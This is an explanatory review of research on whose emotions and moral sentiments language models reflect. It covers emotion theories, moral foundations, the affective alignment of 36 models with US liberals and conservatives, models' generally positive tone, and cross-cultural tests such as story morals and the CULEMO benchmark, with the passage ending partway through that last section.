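# Whose emotions and moral sentiments language models express, across cultures and languages

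## What emotion and moral sentiment are, and what it means for a model to represent a group's feelings

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained on very large collections of text to produce more text. Their writing has an emotional and moral tone. A model's short post about abortion may sound angry or hopeful, and a model asked how a man would feel after a quarrel with his brother will readily name an emotion. People respond to such prompts differently, partly according to their country, language, religion and politics, so researchers have begun to ask whose responses the models' answers resemble.

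Two texts can take the same position but express opposite feelings. *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives two statements in favor of wearing masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. One praises every mask as "a badge of honor", and the other mourns the people who died because others went without. The paper calls the combined emotional and moral tone of a text its affect. To compare a model's affect with a population's, a researcher has to decide what counts as an emotion or a moral concern, and psychologists disagree about both.

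### Classifying emotions

Turdubaeva and Lee (2026) observe in *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* that most work on emotion in text uses either a list of categories or a set of continuous dimensions. Anger is a useful example because it appears in all the main schemes, but the emotions placed alongside it differ between them.

The American psychologist Paul Ekman worked with a short list of basic emotions, usually happiness, fear, anger, sadness, disgust and surprise. The list alone doesn't show whether anger is closer to disgust or to happiness.

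Robert Plutchik, also an American psychologist, arranged eight primary emotions in a wheel: joy, trust, fear, surprise, sadness, disgust, anger and anticipation. Similar emotions are next to each other, opposites are across from each other, and mixtures fall in between. The full version, illustrated in Macmillan's *A model of primary emotions*, is a cone whose height represents intensity. For example, anger is between disgust and anticipation, and opposite fear. Its milder form is annoyance and its stronger form is rage.

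James Russell's 1980 circumplex describes emotions along two axes: valence, or how pleasant a state is, and arousal, or how activated the person is. It has no basic emotions. Anger is unpleasant and highly activated. The diagram in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of Russell places it next to fear and near "stressed" and "nervous".

Plutchik places anger and fear opposite each other, while Russell places them close together. Both placements make sense, since the two emotions prompt opposite actions, attack and flight, but may feel similarly bad and agitated. The choice between them affects the results. If people write angrily about an event and a language model writes fearfully, a researcher who measures valence and arousal will find a near match, while one who measures distance around Plutchik's wheel will find the largest possible mismatch. He et al. track eleven emotions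 and weight them by their distance on the wheel.

### Universal or constructed

Darwin argued in 1872 that the chief human expressions are the same throughout the world. In the 1960s the psychologist Silvan Tomkins revived the idea, proposing inborn "affect programs" in the brain that trigger a characteristic pattern of expression, bodily change and motivation. Ekman (1993) recalls that Tomkins then helped both him and another psychologist, Carroll Izard, design cross-cultural studies of the face without telling either about the other. Working independently, both found high agreement across literate Western and Eastern cultures about which emotion word fits which face. Basic emotion theory grew from this work, and its supporters hold that a small set of distinct emotions evolved in all humans.

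Most emotion researchers accept some kind of universality. *The Universality of Emotion* (Irish, 2025) cites a survey in which 88 percent of them agreed that there is compelling evidence for universals in "any aspect of emotion". Agreeing with that wording requires accepting only one universal aspect, and the dispute is over individual emotions. Critics say that studies of facial expressions do not reflect the conditions in which people express emotion, that context and the words viewers are given help them see an emotion in a face, and that one expression can signal several emotions. They add that nobody has convincingly shown a distinctive bodily response for each basic emotion. Defenders reply that people regulate their emotions, which masks these responses, and that laboratory stimuli may be too weak to produce them. They can also point to a 2016 brain imaging study in which Heini Saarimäki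 and colleagues distinguished six basic emotions by patterns of activity spread across the brain, and the patterns carried over from one person to another.

Psychological constructionists, of whom Lisa Feldman Barrett is the best known, draw a more radical conclusion. They think people are always in some state of "core affect", a blend of pleasure or displeasure with high or low arousal. An emotion arises when a person combines that state with other ingredients, none of them specific to emotion, and the same ingredients can produce different emotions. For Barrett, to be afraid is to categorize an unpleasant, highly aroused state under the concept of fear. Opponents object that infants and animals would then have no emotions, and that adults could never mislabel their own. Russell, also a constructionist, avoids some of these objections by allowing an emotional episode to happen without any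 categorizing. Social constructionists such as James Averill instead emphasize the roles and rules of a society.

For language models, the dispute is about whether an emotion word and its translation name the same emotion. If basic emotions are universal, "anger" and its Japanese equivalent name the same state, and a model can be wrong only about who shows it, when and how openly. If cultures construct emotions, the two words may not name the same experience. Most comparisons of models with people, though, need only assume that populations differ in how often, how openly and in which situations they express an emotion. Universalists accept this, and the standard concept for it comes from Ekman and his colleagues.

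Display rules are learned cultural rules about which emotions to show in which company. Matsumoto (1990) recounts the experiment that documented them, in which American and Japanese participants watched a stressful film. When alone, both groups showed the same facial signs of disgust, fear and distress, but with an experimenter present, the Japanese viewers smiled to mask their negative feelings. According to a later account by Matsumoto, the participants did not know they were being filmed. Posts, reviews and comments are also displays to an audience, so a model trained on them learns what people show. A close match between a model's output and a country's posts is therefore weaker evidence of what people there feel than of what they show.

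Pride and shame are the usual test case for such differences. *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, 2023) summarizes psychological research showing that people in Western cultures express pride openly, while people in Eastern cultures tend to inhibit it, express shame more often and regard shame as more desirable. It also reports that children acquire these habits very young. Comparing the United States and Japan in Russell's terms, Havaldar and colleagues therefore expect English "pride" to be more pleasant and more activated than its Japanese counterpart, and English "shame" to be more unpleasant. "Eastern" and "Western" are coarse groupings, and a comparison of two rich countries is limited evidence about either.

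In a much wider comparison, published in *Science* in 2019, Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues studied 2,474 languages. They used colexification, where a language has one word for two related concepts, to build a network of emotion concepts for each of 20 major language families. *The Meaning of Emotion* (Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, 2019) gives the example of "surprise", which is closely tied to fear in Austronesian languages and to hope and wanting in Tai-Kadai languages. Families that are geographically closer have more similar networks. Across all the families, valence and arousal best predicted which concepts belong together.

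That result partly supports both camps, since the broad dimensions of emotion look common to humanity while the finer divisions seem to vary. However, shared vocabulary is indirect evidence about feeling, and other methods show less variation. Irish describes a study in which speakers of Chinese, English and Japanese gave much the same meanings to 15 common emotion terms, with small but real differences.

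### Moral sentiment and moral foundations

"Moral sentiment" has two meanings. In philosophy, notably in Hume and Adam Smith, it is a feeling of approval or disapproval. In text analysis, it is the moral concern that a text expresses. For example, a post accusing a politician of betraying the country expresses loyalty, and a post about hungry children expresses care. He et al. use the term in the second sense. They run each post through a classifier, a program that gives a confidence score for each concern. A civil servant's dry paragraph on child nutrition could score high on care while expressing little feeling.

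The usual list of moral concerns comes from Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004 to explain how moralities can differ so sharply and still share familiar themes. They argued that people everywhere have access to a few kinds of moral intuition, and that each society builds its own rules on them. The original five are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the idea with a finding from India. Brahmins there considered it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death, because doing so violated purity. Westerners see nothing wrong in either act. According to the theory, the Brahmins' rules are local but build on an intuition about purity that is widely available.

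Researchers measured the five moral foundations with the 30-item Moral Foundations Questionnaire of 2011. Respondents rate how relevant certain considerations are to their moral judgments, such as whether some people were treated differently from others. They also rate how much they agree with statements such as that people should not do disgusting things even if nobody is harmed. In the United States, liberals score slightly higher on care and fairness, and conservatives score higher on loyalty, authority and purity.

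The main objection is that all this fits some societies better than others. Most psychology samples come from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. Atari and colleagues treat being WEIRD as a matter of degree, measured by cultural distance from a country such as the United States. Even the early comparison of Eastern and Western respondents relied on volunteers who answered in English on a Western academic website. When researchers later gave a shorter version of the questionnaire to people in 27 countries, in each country's official language, the answers did not group into the five concerns as the theory predicts, according to *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a 2026 review. Where that happens, a gap between two countries' loyalty scores may reflect how people read the items rather than how much they value loyalty.

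In American data, care and fairness form one cluster and loyalty, authority and purity another, with no link between them, while in Iranian data the foundations are densely connected. Translators also had trouble with an item about acts being "unnatural". However, Doğruyol and colleagues (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, recovered the five factors across 30 societies. Atari and colleagues fault them for sorting those societies into only two groups, WEIRD and non-WEIRD. Doğruyol and colleagues themselves report that items relate to the factors differently in the two groups, which is probably more telling. That difference is reason enough not to compare raw scores from the first questionnaire across countries.

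Atari and colleagues wrote a replacement, known as MFQ-2. They began with 116 statements, cut them down in successive rounds with respondents in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China, and tested the result in 19 populations. The final version has 36 statements, and respondents rate how well each describes them. Its main theoretical change is to replace fairness with two foundations, equality and proportionality. Equality covers intuitions about equal treatment and equal outcomes, while proportionality covers the intuition that people should be rewarded in proportion to merit or contribution. A person can want bonuses to go to the hardest workers and also want a smaller gap between rich and poor, so the two foundations are not opposite ends of one scale.

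Using the new instrument, Atari and colleagues found stronger endorsement of purity and loyalty in less WEIRD populations, such as those of Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Morocco. Equality was more central to the network of moral concerns in WEIRD populations, and proportionality was more central in less WEIRD ones. Religious differences were larger than national ones, which is a problem for any study that compares a model with "Egyptians" or "Americans" as a single group. The revision leaves open how many foundations there are. Liberty, honor and ownership remain candidates, but none yet has a measure that works across cultures. The classifier that He and colleagues use still scores the original five foundations, so it cannot distinguish a demand for equal shares from a demand that people get what they deserve.

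### How training could give a model a tone

A base model is trained only to predict the next piece of text, so its tone depends on who wrote the training text and what they were writing about. If one group wrote most of the available posts about an event, the most likely continuation of a sentence about that event will have that group's tone. He et al. suspect that something like this happened with COVID-19, because liberal voices dominated discussion of it on social media. Language also affects a model's tone. Havaldar et al. point out that developers train multilingual models on text centered on English, and that some explicitly train a model to represent an English sentence and its translation as the same point. Such a model can represent little difference between English "shame" and the Japanese word for it.

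Developers turn a base model into an instruction-tuned model by training it further to follow instructions and to give answers that people rate as good or that fit written principles. Part of this training may use sample answers, each with its own tone. In another part, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters judge the model's answers, and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. Raters who prefer calm, warm replies to bitter ones would push the model toward calm and warmth on every subject, even those most people are bitter about. The raters come from particular places too, and the developers choose them and write their guidelines. He and colleagues list online writers, crowdworkers and possibly developers as sources of a model's leanings. Measuring how much each contributes would require comparing the same model before and after each stage.

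### Four meanings of "represent"

The claim that a model represents Americans better than Egyptians can mean several things. Testing each meaning requires different data from the reference population, the human group researchers compare the model with.

Representing a group's feelings may mean that a model writes with the same mix of emotions as the group. He et al. test this with a method called default prompting, in which they ask a model for tweets on a topic without naming any group or viewpoint. They then measure the model's affective alignment, which is how closely the mix of emotions in its tweets matches the mix in real tweets from the group. A model that wrote only mildly optimistic tweets would score poorly, even if each one sounded natural.

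A different claim is that the model correctly predicts what members of the group feel. Turdubaeva and Lee test this with short reports in which students from 15 countries described emotional events in their own lives, such as a serious argument with someone dear to them. In this task, which researchers call emotion attribution, the model has to name the emotion the student felt, and its answer is correct if it matches the emotion the student reported. A model can do this well and still write in a tone quite unlike the group's.

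Representing a group can also mean answering questionnaires as its members do. For example, a model's ratings on MFQ-2 might be close to the Moroccan average. But a model could achieve this by giving nearly the same answers every time, while answers from a real sample of Moroccans would vary more.

Finally, representing a group's feelings can mean imitating the group on request. Steering means telling a model to answer as a member of a named group, using an instruction called a persona prompt ("You are a person from Zambia"). A good imitation is evidence that the model has learned some picture of Zambians, which may be a stereotype. It doesn't show how the model writes when nobody mentions Zambia.

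Even together, these abilities don't show that a model feels anything. They are also hard to test separately. Turdubaeva and Lee assign the model a nationality before asking it to name the emotion, so a wrong answer about a Zambian student's quarrel could come from an inaccurate picture of Zambians or from a misreading of the quarrel.

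## Model-written text compared with what people write

He and colleagues took their human writing from Twitter, where Americans had argued about COVID-19 and abortion. The COVID-19 collection contains about 9 million original tweets, after filtering, from January 2020 to December 2021. The abortion collection contains about 12 million tweets from January 2022 to January 2023. In the middle of that period, the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, the 1973 decision that had protected abortion rights nationwide.

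The researchers classified writers as liberal or conservative using Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of the news sites they linked to, so someone who mostly shared left-leaning outlets counted as a liberal. This method can't place people who never share news, so the two reference populations are politically engaged Twitter users rather than liberals and conservatives in general. The researchers then divided the collections into 26 and 24 narrower topics, such as "COVID-19 mask mandates and policies", and used those with at least 1,000 tweets from each side.

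The researchers asked 36 models, released in 2022 and 2023, to write tweets on the same topics. Base models were given an opening to continue, such as "Here's a tweet regarding" followed by the topic. Instruction-tuned models were given a request, such as to share their thoughts on the topic in a tweet. There were ten wordings for each kind of model, and ten more for steering, which added a liberal or conservative viewpoint. Each model wrote 2,000 tweets per topic, with the wording drawn at random each time so that one odd phrasing could not skew the results. The contrast between default and steered prompts comes from earlier work on opinions, including a study by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues that compared models' answers to opinion polls with those of Americans.

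Two classifiers then scored all the human and model-written tweets. SpanEmo scored the eleven emotions, and DAMF scored the five moral foundations, with separate scores for upholding a foundation and violating it, such as care and harm. The average scores on a topic form its affect profile.

### The affective alignment score

The study measures the gap between a human profile and a model's profile with the Jensen-Shannon distance. If the two profiles are p and q, the calculation starts from their average, m. It then measures how far each profile is from m, using a quantity called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, averages the two results and takes the square root:

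distance(p, q) = √(½ D(p‖m) + ½ D(q‖m)), where D(p‖m) = Σ p log(p/m)

The sum runs over the emotions, and the value under the root is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) notes that this divergence lies between 0 and 1 with base-2 logarithms, so the distance does too. Affective alignment is one minus the distance, averaged over the topics. A score of 1 means the profiles are identical, and a score of 0 means they have no emotion in common.

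An invented example with four emotions shows how the score behaves. Group B's writing is slightly more optimistic and less angry than group A's, and the model's is much more optimistic than either.

| | Anger | Sadness | Fear | Optimism | Alignment with A | Alignment with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Group B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.89 | 1 |
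| Cheerful model | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Less cheerful model | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

The cheerful model writes much more positively about everything than either group does, so it seems to lean toward B, the more optimistic of the two. It may have learned nothing in particular from B. If A were conservatives and B liberals, a researcher could easily report this as a liberal bias.

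The researchers weight each emotion profile by multiplying it by a table of how close the emotions are on Plutchik's wheel. Neighbors such as joy and trust score 0.75 and opposites score 0, so joy in a tweet also counts partly as trust. The researchers leave the moral foundations unweighted because nobody has worked out a comparable structure for them.

The weighting has the awkward side effect of penalizing a model less for writing optimistically where people write angrily than for writing fearfully. Optimism is not one of Plutchik's eight primary emotions, so the researchers place it between joy and anticipation, and anticipation is next to anger. As a result, anger has a proximity of 0.625 to optimism but only 0.5 to sadness and 0 to fear. In the example, after the weighted profiles are rescaled to sum to one, the groups align with each other at about 0.97, and the cheerful model aligns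 at 0.85 with A and 0.88 with B. The apparent lean toward B shrinks from 0.10 to about 0.02.

### What the 36 models wrote

Under default prompting, the tone of nearly all the models' tweets was further from that of liberals and of conservatives than the two groups were from each other. GPT-3.5, one of the most capable models in the set, was more misaligned than the base models. The comparison is hard for models, though, because liberals and conservatives were on the same platform, reacting to the same news in the same weeks, while the models received only a topic and no specific event, such as a mask mandate, to react to.

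On COVID-19, all the models were closer to liberals than to conservatives, and the difference was statistically significant. On abortion, some models were slightly closer to liberals and others slightly closer to conservatives, but the differences were not significant.

Steering had almost no effect on base models, which wrote with much the same mix of emotions whichever side they were told to represent. The researchers acknowledge that better prompts might have worked. On COVID-19, 8 of the 12 instruction-tuned models moved closer to the group they were told to imitate. Either instruction brought these models closer to both groups, and the conservative instruction did so more than the liberal one. Nearly all of them were still less aligned with the human groups than those groups were with each other, and they remained closer to liberals by about the same margin as before. Steering made less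 difference on abortion.

The profiles for mask mandates help explain this. By default, tweets from GPT-3.5 and from Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model made by Meta, contained much less anger and disgust than people's tweets and much more optimism. They also expressed more care and loyalty, and less concern with harm and subversion. The models' tweets were concentrated in fewer emotions than people's. When the models were told to write as conservatives, their tweets shifted toward negative emotions and were spread more evenly across emotions, which made them more like the tweets of people from both parties. He et al. interpret this as a sign that the models implicitly associate conservatives with negative feeling.

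### Is the liberal lean political?

The researchers suspect that liberal posts in the training text caused the models' liberal lean on COVID-19. They say the models show no lean on abortion because people had been writing about it in many other places for decades. But in their own data, liberal tweets outnumber conservative ones by about six to one on COVID-19 and about seven to one on abortion, if a tweet counts once for each topic it touches. The explanation therefore depends on the older writing about abortion being more balanced and outweighing the tweets. That is plausible, especially as some of the abortion tweets are probably too recent for the models to have trained on, but nobody has measured it.

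A cheerful tone could produce the same results. Any cheerful model would look liberal on COVID-19 if liberals tweeted about it a little more optimistically than conservatives did, and neutral on abortion if both sides were about equally bleak about it.

He and colleagues conclude from the failure of steering that the imbalance is "deeply entrenched" in the models. However, the example above behaves in the same way. In its last row, the model's optimism drops from 0.7 to 0.5, and the difference goes to the three negative emotions. Its alignment with both groups rises, but the gap between the two alignment scores stays at 0.10. Similarly, when the researchers told real models to write as conservatives, the output became less cheerful and closer to both groups but still leaned the same way.

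To decide between the two explanations, we would need to know how optimistic each side was across all the topics, but the paper shows full profiles for only one topic from each collection. Until someone checks, the finding that the models' tone differed from both groups' is much more secure than the finding that it was liberal.

The classifiers add some uncertainty to both findings. SpanEmo's F1 score, which combines how many of its labels are correct with how many emotions it catches, was 0.71 on a standard set of tweets. DAMF also scored 0.71 on a hand-labeled sample of the COVID-19 tweets. The researchers argue that such errors matter little because the same classifier labels both kinds of text. This is right only if it makes similar errors on both, and it may not, because the classifiers were trained mainly on text that people wrote. If they mistake people's sarcasm for joy, for example,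 they will make people look more cheerful than they are and understate how much models differ from them.

The reference populations are also narrow, since they include only Americans on one platform, grouped only by politics. The team planned to look at race, age and culture next, according to USC Viterbi's *Not Feeling It* (2024).

### The missing anger in newer models

In the closest later study on the same subject, *Modeling Event-Conditioned Emotional Expression Response with LLM Agents*, Marigliano, Carragher and Carley (2026) had GPT-4o mini, a 2024 OpenAI model, react to the end of Roe v. Wade as 537 invented Americans and Canadians. For human data, they used Facebook users' reactions to news links, such as "Angry" and "Haha".

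When the prompts gave only demographic details, the posts scored 0.227 for anger, 0.060 for fear and 0.100 for sadness. When the prompts also gave each character's personality traits, moral values and likely emotions, anger fell to 0.100, while fear rose to 0.457 and sadness to 0.566. The researchers calculated the likely emotions with a formula that raises all three by the same amount when a character opposes an event, so nothing obvious in the prompts explains why anger fell as the other two rose. The paper's anger scores are inconsistent, with national averages near 0.24 but no community above 0.05, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

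In this study, the model reproduced the partisan pattern only in part. On Facebook, left-leaning audiences reacted with more anger and right-leaning audiences with more "Haha". The model's left-leaning characters were also angrier, but its right-leaning characters mainly showed less emotion of any kind. The researchers also built some of the left-right difference into the prompts by assigning the characters moral values according to their politics.

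*Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested how four models responded to about 23,000 real posts on climate change from Twitter and Reddit. All four, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, wrote with less emotional intensity than people, and they often turned negative posts into neutral or even positive ones. In one task, the model had to continue the post as if it were the author. When Google's Gemma did this, only 34 percent of the angry posts were still angry and 38 percent of the fearful posts were still fearful.

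Editing allows a closer comparison because the writer and the argument stay the same. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people and models revised the same human essays. Human revisions typically changed the amount of language in any emotional category by less than 5 percent. The models increased positive language by 37 to 54 percent and language related to trust by 17 to 53 percent, even where the original was critical or skeptical.

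The positive tone also appears when models write as members of a group. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026) compares posts from Reddit's disability forums with posts that three models wrote as people with disabilities. The models' posts were mostly positive and favored words such as "grateful" and "proud". Part of this gap may exist because people often go to the forums with a problem.

In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025), conversations between models were more positive than human chats, with some exceptions. The two reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were less positive than the other models, and OpenAI's o3 did not differ significantly from people on one of the two sets of human chats.

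A bigger exception comes from medical training, where actors play patients so that students can practice. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) reports that 69 percent of the actors' replies were emotionally neutral. For models playing the same kind of role, the neutral share was 18 percentage points lower. Fear and disgust were each about 7 points more common than in the actors' replies, and sadness about 5 points more common. Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest to the actors and Mixtral-8x7B was furthest from them.

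One explanation that fits most of these results is that the models write the emotion they associate with a role, such as distress for a patient, civic optimism for a member of the public with views on masks, and something angrier for a conservative. Real people in these roles are more varied, and real patients are often matter-of-fact. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, though, and the models in these studies are mostly from 2024 and 2025, so the newest ones may behave differently.

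### Whether training causes the positive tone

He et al. suspect that developers train models to be relentlessly optimistic because they worry about risks. Both models whose profiles the paper discusses had already been instruction-tuned, so the profiles can't show what the models were like before that.

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, come closer to testing whether later training makes models' writing less human, because their nine models include both base and instruction-tuned versions. They asked each model to reply to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the manner of a particular user, then trained a classifier to tell these replies from human ones. The classifier was right at least 85 percent of the time. Hostile language and words for positive emotion, affection and optimism were among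 the features that distinguished the models' replies from the human ones. Several of the base models were harder to detect than the instruction-tuned ones, which is consistent with later training making the writing less human.

Instruction tuning may not be the only cause of the difference in tone. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B was among the hardest models to detect, but also among those that differed from people on the most categories of topic and emotion. A base model can imitate the slang and short sentences of online writing without expressing the same emotions as people do.

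The same study suggests why steering has so little effect. Describing the user in the prompt had almost no effect on how easily a classifier could detect model-written text, and sometimes made detection easier. Adding ten of the user's earlier replies lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant earlier posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. With the best setup for each model, the number of categories that distinguished models from people on X fell from 15 or more to 7, although positive emotion was still among them. If this holds for political groups, telling a model to write like a conservative is a weak test of what it can do, and including a few dozen real conservative tweets in the prompt would be a better one.

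Cho and Koshiyama (2026) studied more recent models in *OptimismBench*, but their results may not directly test the training explanation because they measured optimism in predictions rather than tone. They asked 16 models for the probability that something would succeed and, separately, that it would fail. They classed 14 models, including GPT-5.4, as optimistic and two Claude models as pessimistic. Instruction-tuned models scored higher on optimism than their base versions in all four Llama pairs, but lower in all five pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family.

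However, their score equals the probability a model gives to success plus the probability it gives to failure, minus 100. A model that gives success a 40 percent chance and failure an 80 percent chance therefore scores +20 and counts as optimistic, although it rates failure as twice as likely. The score measures whether the two answers add up to more than 100, which is a real inconsistency but a different one. The opposite shifts in Llama and Qwen do suggest that the effects of training depend on the developer, so it is probably too simple to say that training makes models optimistic.

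### The morals that models and people draw from stories

The models in the 2024 study concentrated on a few emotions and moral concerns. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) looked for similar narrowness outside American politics by asking people and models for the moral of a story. Readers can reasonably disagree about a story's moral. One person may learn from the fable of the ant and the grasshopper that hard work pays off, and another that those who have plenty should share.

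Researchers chose 14 novels from countries with different main languages, including Egypt, Korea, Brazil and Hungary. They used translation software to put each novel's Wikipedia plot summary into all 14 languages, which gave 196 passages. For each passage, three people who were fluent in its language and lived in the matching country each wrote a moral, for a total of 588. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote morals for the same passages. They were prompted to imagine being a native speaker who grew up in the country.

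To compare two morals, the researchers converted each into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how similar the lists were. Higher scores mean closer meanings. Morals written by two people about the same story in the same language had an average similarity of 0.429. The average was 0.472 between a person and GPT-4o, and 0.473 between a person and Gemini. On average, then, a reader's moral was closer to one written by either of these models than to one written by another reader from the same country. The five smaller models scored lower, between 0.340 and 0.403.

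A bland answer would also achieve this result, without representing people especially well. If the morals people write vary widely, an answer in the middle will be fairly close to all of them. Wu and Piper interpret the result this way, and the comparison across languages supports their interpretation. Human morals for the same story in different languages had an average similarity of about 0.42, compared with 0.677 for GPT-4o's and 0.571 for Gemini's. The smaller models ranged from 0.541 to 0.587 in the paper's detailed results, although Wu and Piper write in the main text that two of them varied more than people.

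For example, nearly all of GPT-4o's 14 morals for a Dutch detective novel mention justice, as do half of Gemini's. Only one of the 14 human morals printed beside them does. A Czech reader concluded that "even an old hand can make a mistake", and an American reader concluded that you should trust your gut.

The models' morals vary less than people's, but it is less clear whether they vary less culturally, because culture explains very little of the variety among people in this experiment. Two people's morals were only about 0.01 less similar when they wrote in different languages than when they wrote in the same one, and the paper gives conflicting figures on whether this difference is significant. Most of the variety missing from the models' morals is variety among individuals, including those from the same country. The study used one story per country and three readers per passage, so it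 could easily have missed larger cultural differences, as could a study that relies on translated plot summaries.

The prompt may also have made the models' morals more uniform. The models were told to give a moral that reflects values "important and widely accepted in your culture", while the human participants only had to state the central lesson. A person told to give a widely accepted lesson would probably write something more conventional too. Under prompts with much the same aim, written in each passage's own language, GPT-4o's morals became more alike across languages, while Gemini's became more varied but still much less varied than people's.

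The researchers replaced about 12 percent of the human morals because they looked as if a chatbot had written them. This could have exaggerated the difference between people and models, but the direction of the results did not change when the researchers put the original morals back.

GPT-4o and Gemini then labeled the morals by which of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values they expressed. With GPT-4o as the labeler, 45 percent of GPT-4o's morals expressed security, compared with 24 percent of Gemini's and 17 percent of people's. For benevolence, meaning care for the people close to you, the figures were 33, 27 and 13 percent. More than a third of the human morals expressed none of the ten values, compared with under 3 percent of the models'. With Gemini as the labeler, the gaps were smaller, but most were in the same direction.

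Wu and Piper also report that models neglect less popular values such as power, achievement and hedonism, but the evidence is thin. Power appears in 2.7 percent of human morals and 1.5 percent of GPT-4o's, or about 16 morals against 3. For achievement, the gap reverses when Gemini does the labeling. The labeling models also wrote many of the morals, which is a weakness because they may detect a value more readily when it is stated in their own style.

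The researchers also showed readers in all 14 language groups pairs of morals for five of the stories and asked which better captured the lesson. Readers slightly favored morals from their own culture when both were written by people. But they tended to choose GPT-4o's moral over a human one, even when the human moral came from their own country and was about the right story. The researchers suggest that general wording and polish may explain this. A survey of which answers users prefer would therefore not have revealed how little the model's answers varied.

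## Tests of how people in different cultures would feel in the same situation

Culture made little difference to the morals that people drew from novels. Culture should matter more in a situation that one culture treats as rude and another as normal, such as a guest keeping their shoes on indoors. Several research teams have asked people in different countries how they would feel in situations like this, and have asked language models the same questions.

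### Early tests of emotion words and awkward situations

In 2023, Havaldar and colleagues tested models in two ways, starting with the emotion words themselves. A model represents each phrase as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Each model arranges these numbers in its own way, so the team couldn't compare embeddings directly across models. Instead, they measured how far "I feel joy" was from phrases for other emotions in one model, did the same in a second model, and calculated the correlation between the two sets of distances. If joy is close to happiness and far from anger in both models, the correlation is high. They did this for 271 emotions and averaged the results.

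Models trained on a single language arranged emotion words in ways that had little in common. The average correlation with the English model was 0.22 for the Spanish model, 0.21 for the Chinese one and 0.06 for the Japanese one. In XLM-RoBERTa, a single model trained on text in many languages, the correlations with English rose to 0.63 for Spanish, 0.44 for Chinese and 0.49 for Japanese. Its arrangement of English words was largely the same as in the English-only model (a correlation of 0.76), but its arrangements for the other languages correlated only 0.32 to 0.38 with those in their single-language models. The team concludes that multilingual training anchors other languages' emotion words to English.

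The direction of this change is more convincing than its size. Different developers had trained the single-language models on different texts, so the models would have disagreed somewhat even if the languages had identical emotion concepts. With a different distance measure, the Spanish and Chinese models' correlations with the English one went from about 0.2 to about -0.2, while the multilingual figures barely changed. The list of 271 emotions also came from English. Machine translation reduced it to 210 distinct Chinese words, and a list made this way leaves out any Chinese emotion that English lacks. XLM-RoBERTa also can't hold a conversation, and researchers have since looked inside models that can.

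The team then tested generated text by giving GPT-3 sentences such as "I received an award in front of my coworkers" and measuring how likely it was to continue with "I feel proud" or "I feel embarrassed". They expected pride to be more likely in English and embarrassment in Japanese. They report no consistent pattern, but their figures show that in all six situations GPT-3 favored "proud" over "embarrassed" by a wider margin in Japanese than in English, the opposite of what they expected. Word length may explain some of this, since longer words tend to get lower probabilities.

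The best-known part of the study used 19 questions about situations that should provoke different feelings in different cultures, such as turning down a neighbor's food. The team gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the questions both in English, with a sentence such as "You live in Japan," and in the local language, with no country mentioned. Eight volunteers, two for each of four languages, rated from 1 to 7 how much each answer resembled what a native speaker would say. For Chinese and Japanese, they rated the answers to the local-language prompts lower than the answers to the English ones.

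For example, the team asked GPT-4 how it would feel about confronting a friend in the friend's home. Answering in English as someone living in Japan, it said it would feel nervous but determined to resolve the problem. In Japanese, it said this would be fun and exciting and would deepen the friendship. That answer may come from the translation rather than a misunderstanding of Japanese culture. The Japanese prompt translates "confronting" as *taiketsu*, which usually suggests a showdown or a contest, so GPT-4 may have interpreted the question as being about a video game.

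The volunteers also gave one rating for both wording and content, so a low score could reflect either awkward Japanese or un-Japanese feelings. Only the English prompts named the country, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the language from the effect of naming the country.

*Are Generative Language Models Multicultural?* (Ahmad, Dudy and colleagues, 2024) extended the list to 37 questions for speakers of Hausa, a major West African language. The researchers told ChatGPT, in English, that it lived in northern Nigeria. On average, 8.2 of 18 native speakers thought a Hausa speaker would probably give ChatGPT's answer, and 5.2 thought not. When the researchers asked about a student using a teacher's first name, ChatGPT answered that it would be "a bit surprised" but ready to appreciate the informality. The researchers say that Hausa speakers would find using the first name very disrespectful.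 Almost none of the native speakers accepted ChatGPT's answer about a young person in one's care moving out at 18.

A sentiment classifier labeled most of ChatGPT's answers neutral and the rest mixed, while the human answers also included some that were clearly positive or negative. The classifier had no training on the English that Hausa speakers write, and the researchers collected only one answer per question from ChatGPT. Still, ChatGPT's tolerant reaction to nearly everything fits the mild tone of other model-written text.

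### The same 400 questions in six countries

These studies relied on people's impressions of a model's answers. Belay, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) instead built *CULEMO*, a benchmark made up of a fixed set of questions with correct answers. Drawing on native speakers, the web and language models, they gathered 400 questions on subjects such as family, clothing, food, sex and privacy. They translated the questions from English into Amharic, Arabic, German, Hindi and Spanish, and native speakers checked the translations.

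At least five people in each of six countries then said what they would feel, choosing from joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt and neutral. If there was no majority, two more people answered. The majority answer was treated as the correct one for that country. These answers often differed between countries. They were the same for Ethiopia and the United Arab Emirates on 55 percent of the questions, but for Germany and India on only 29 percent.

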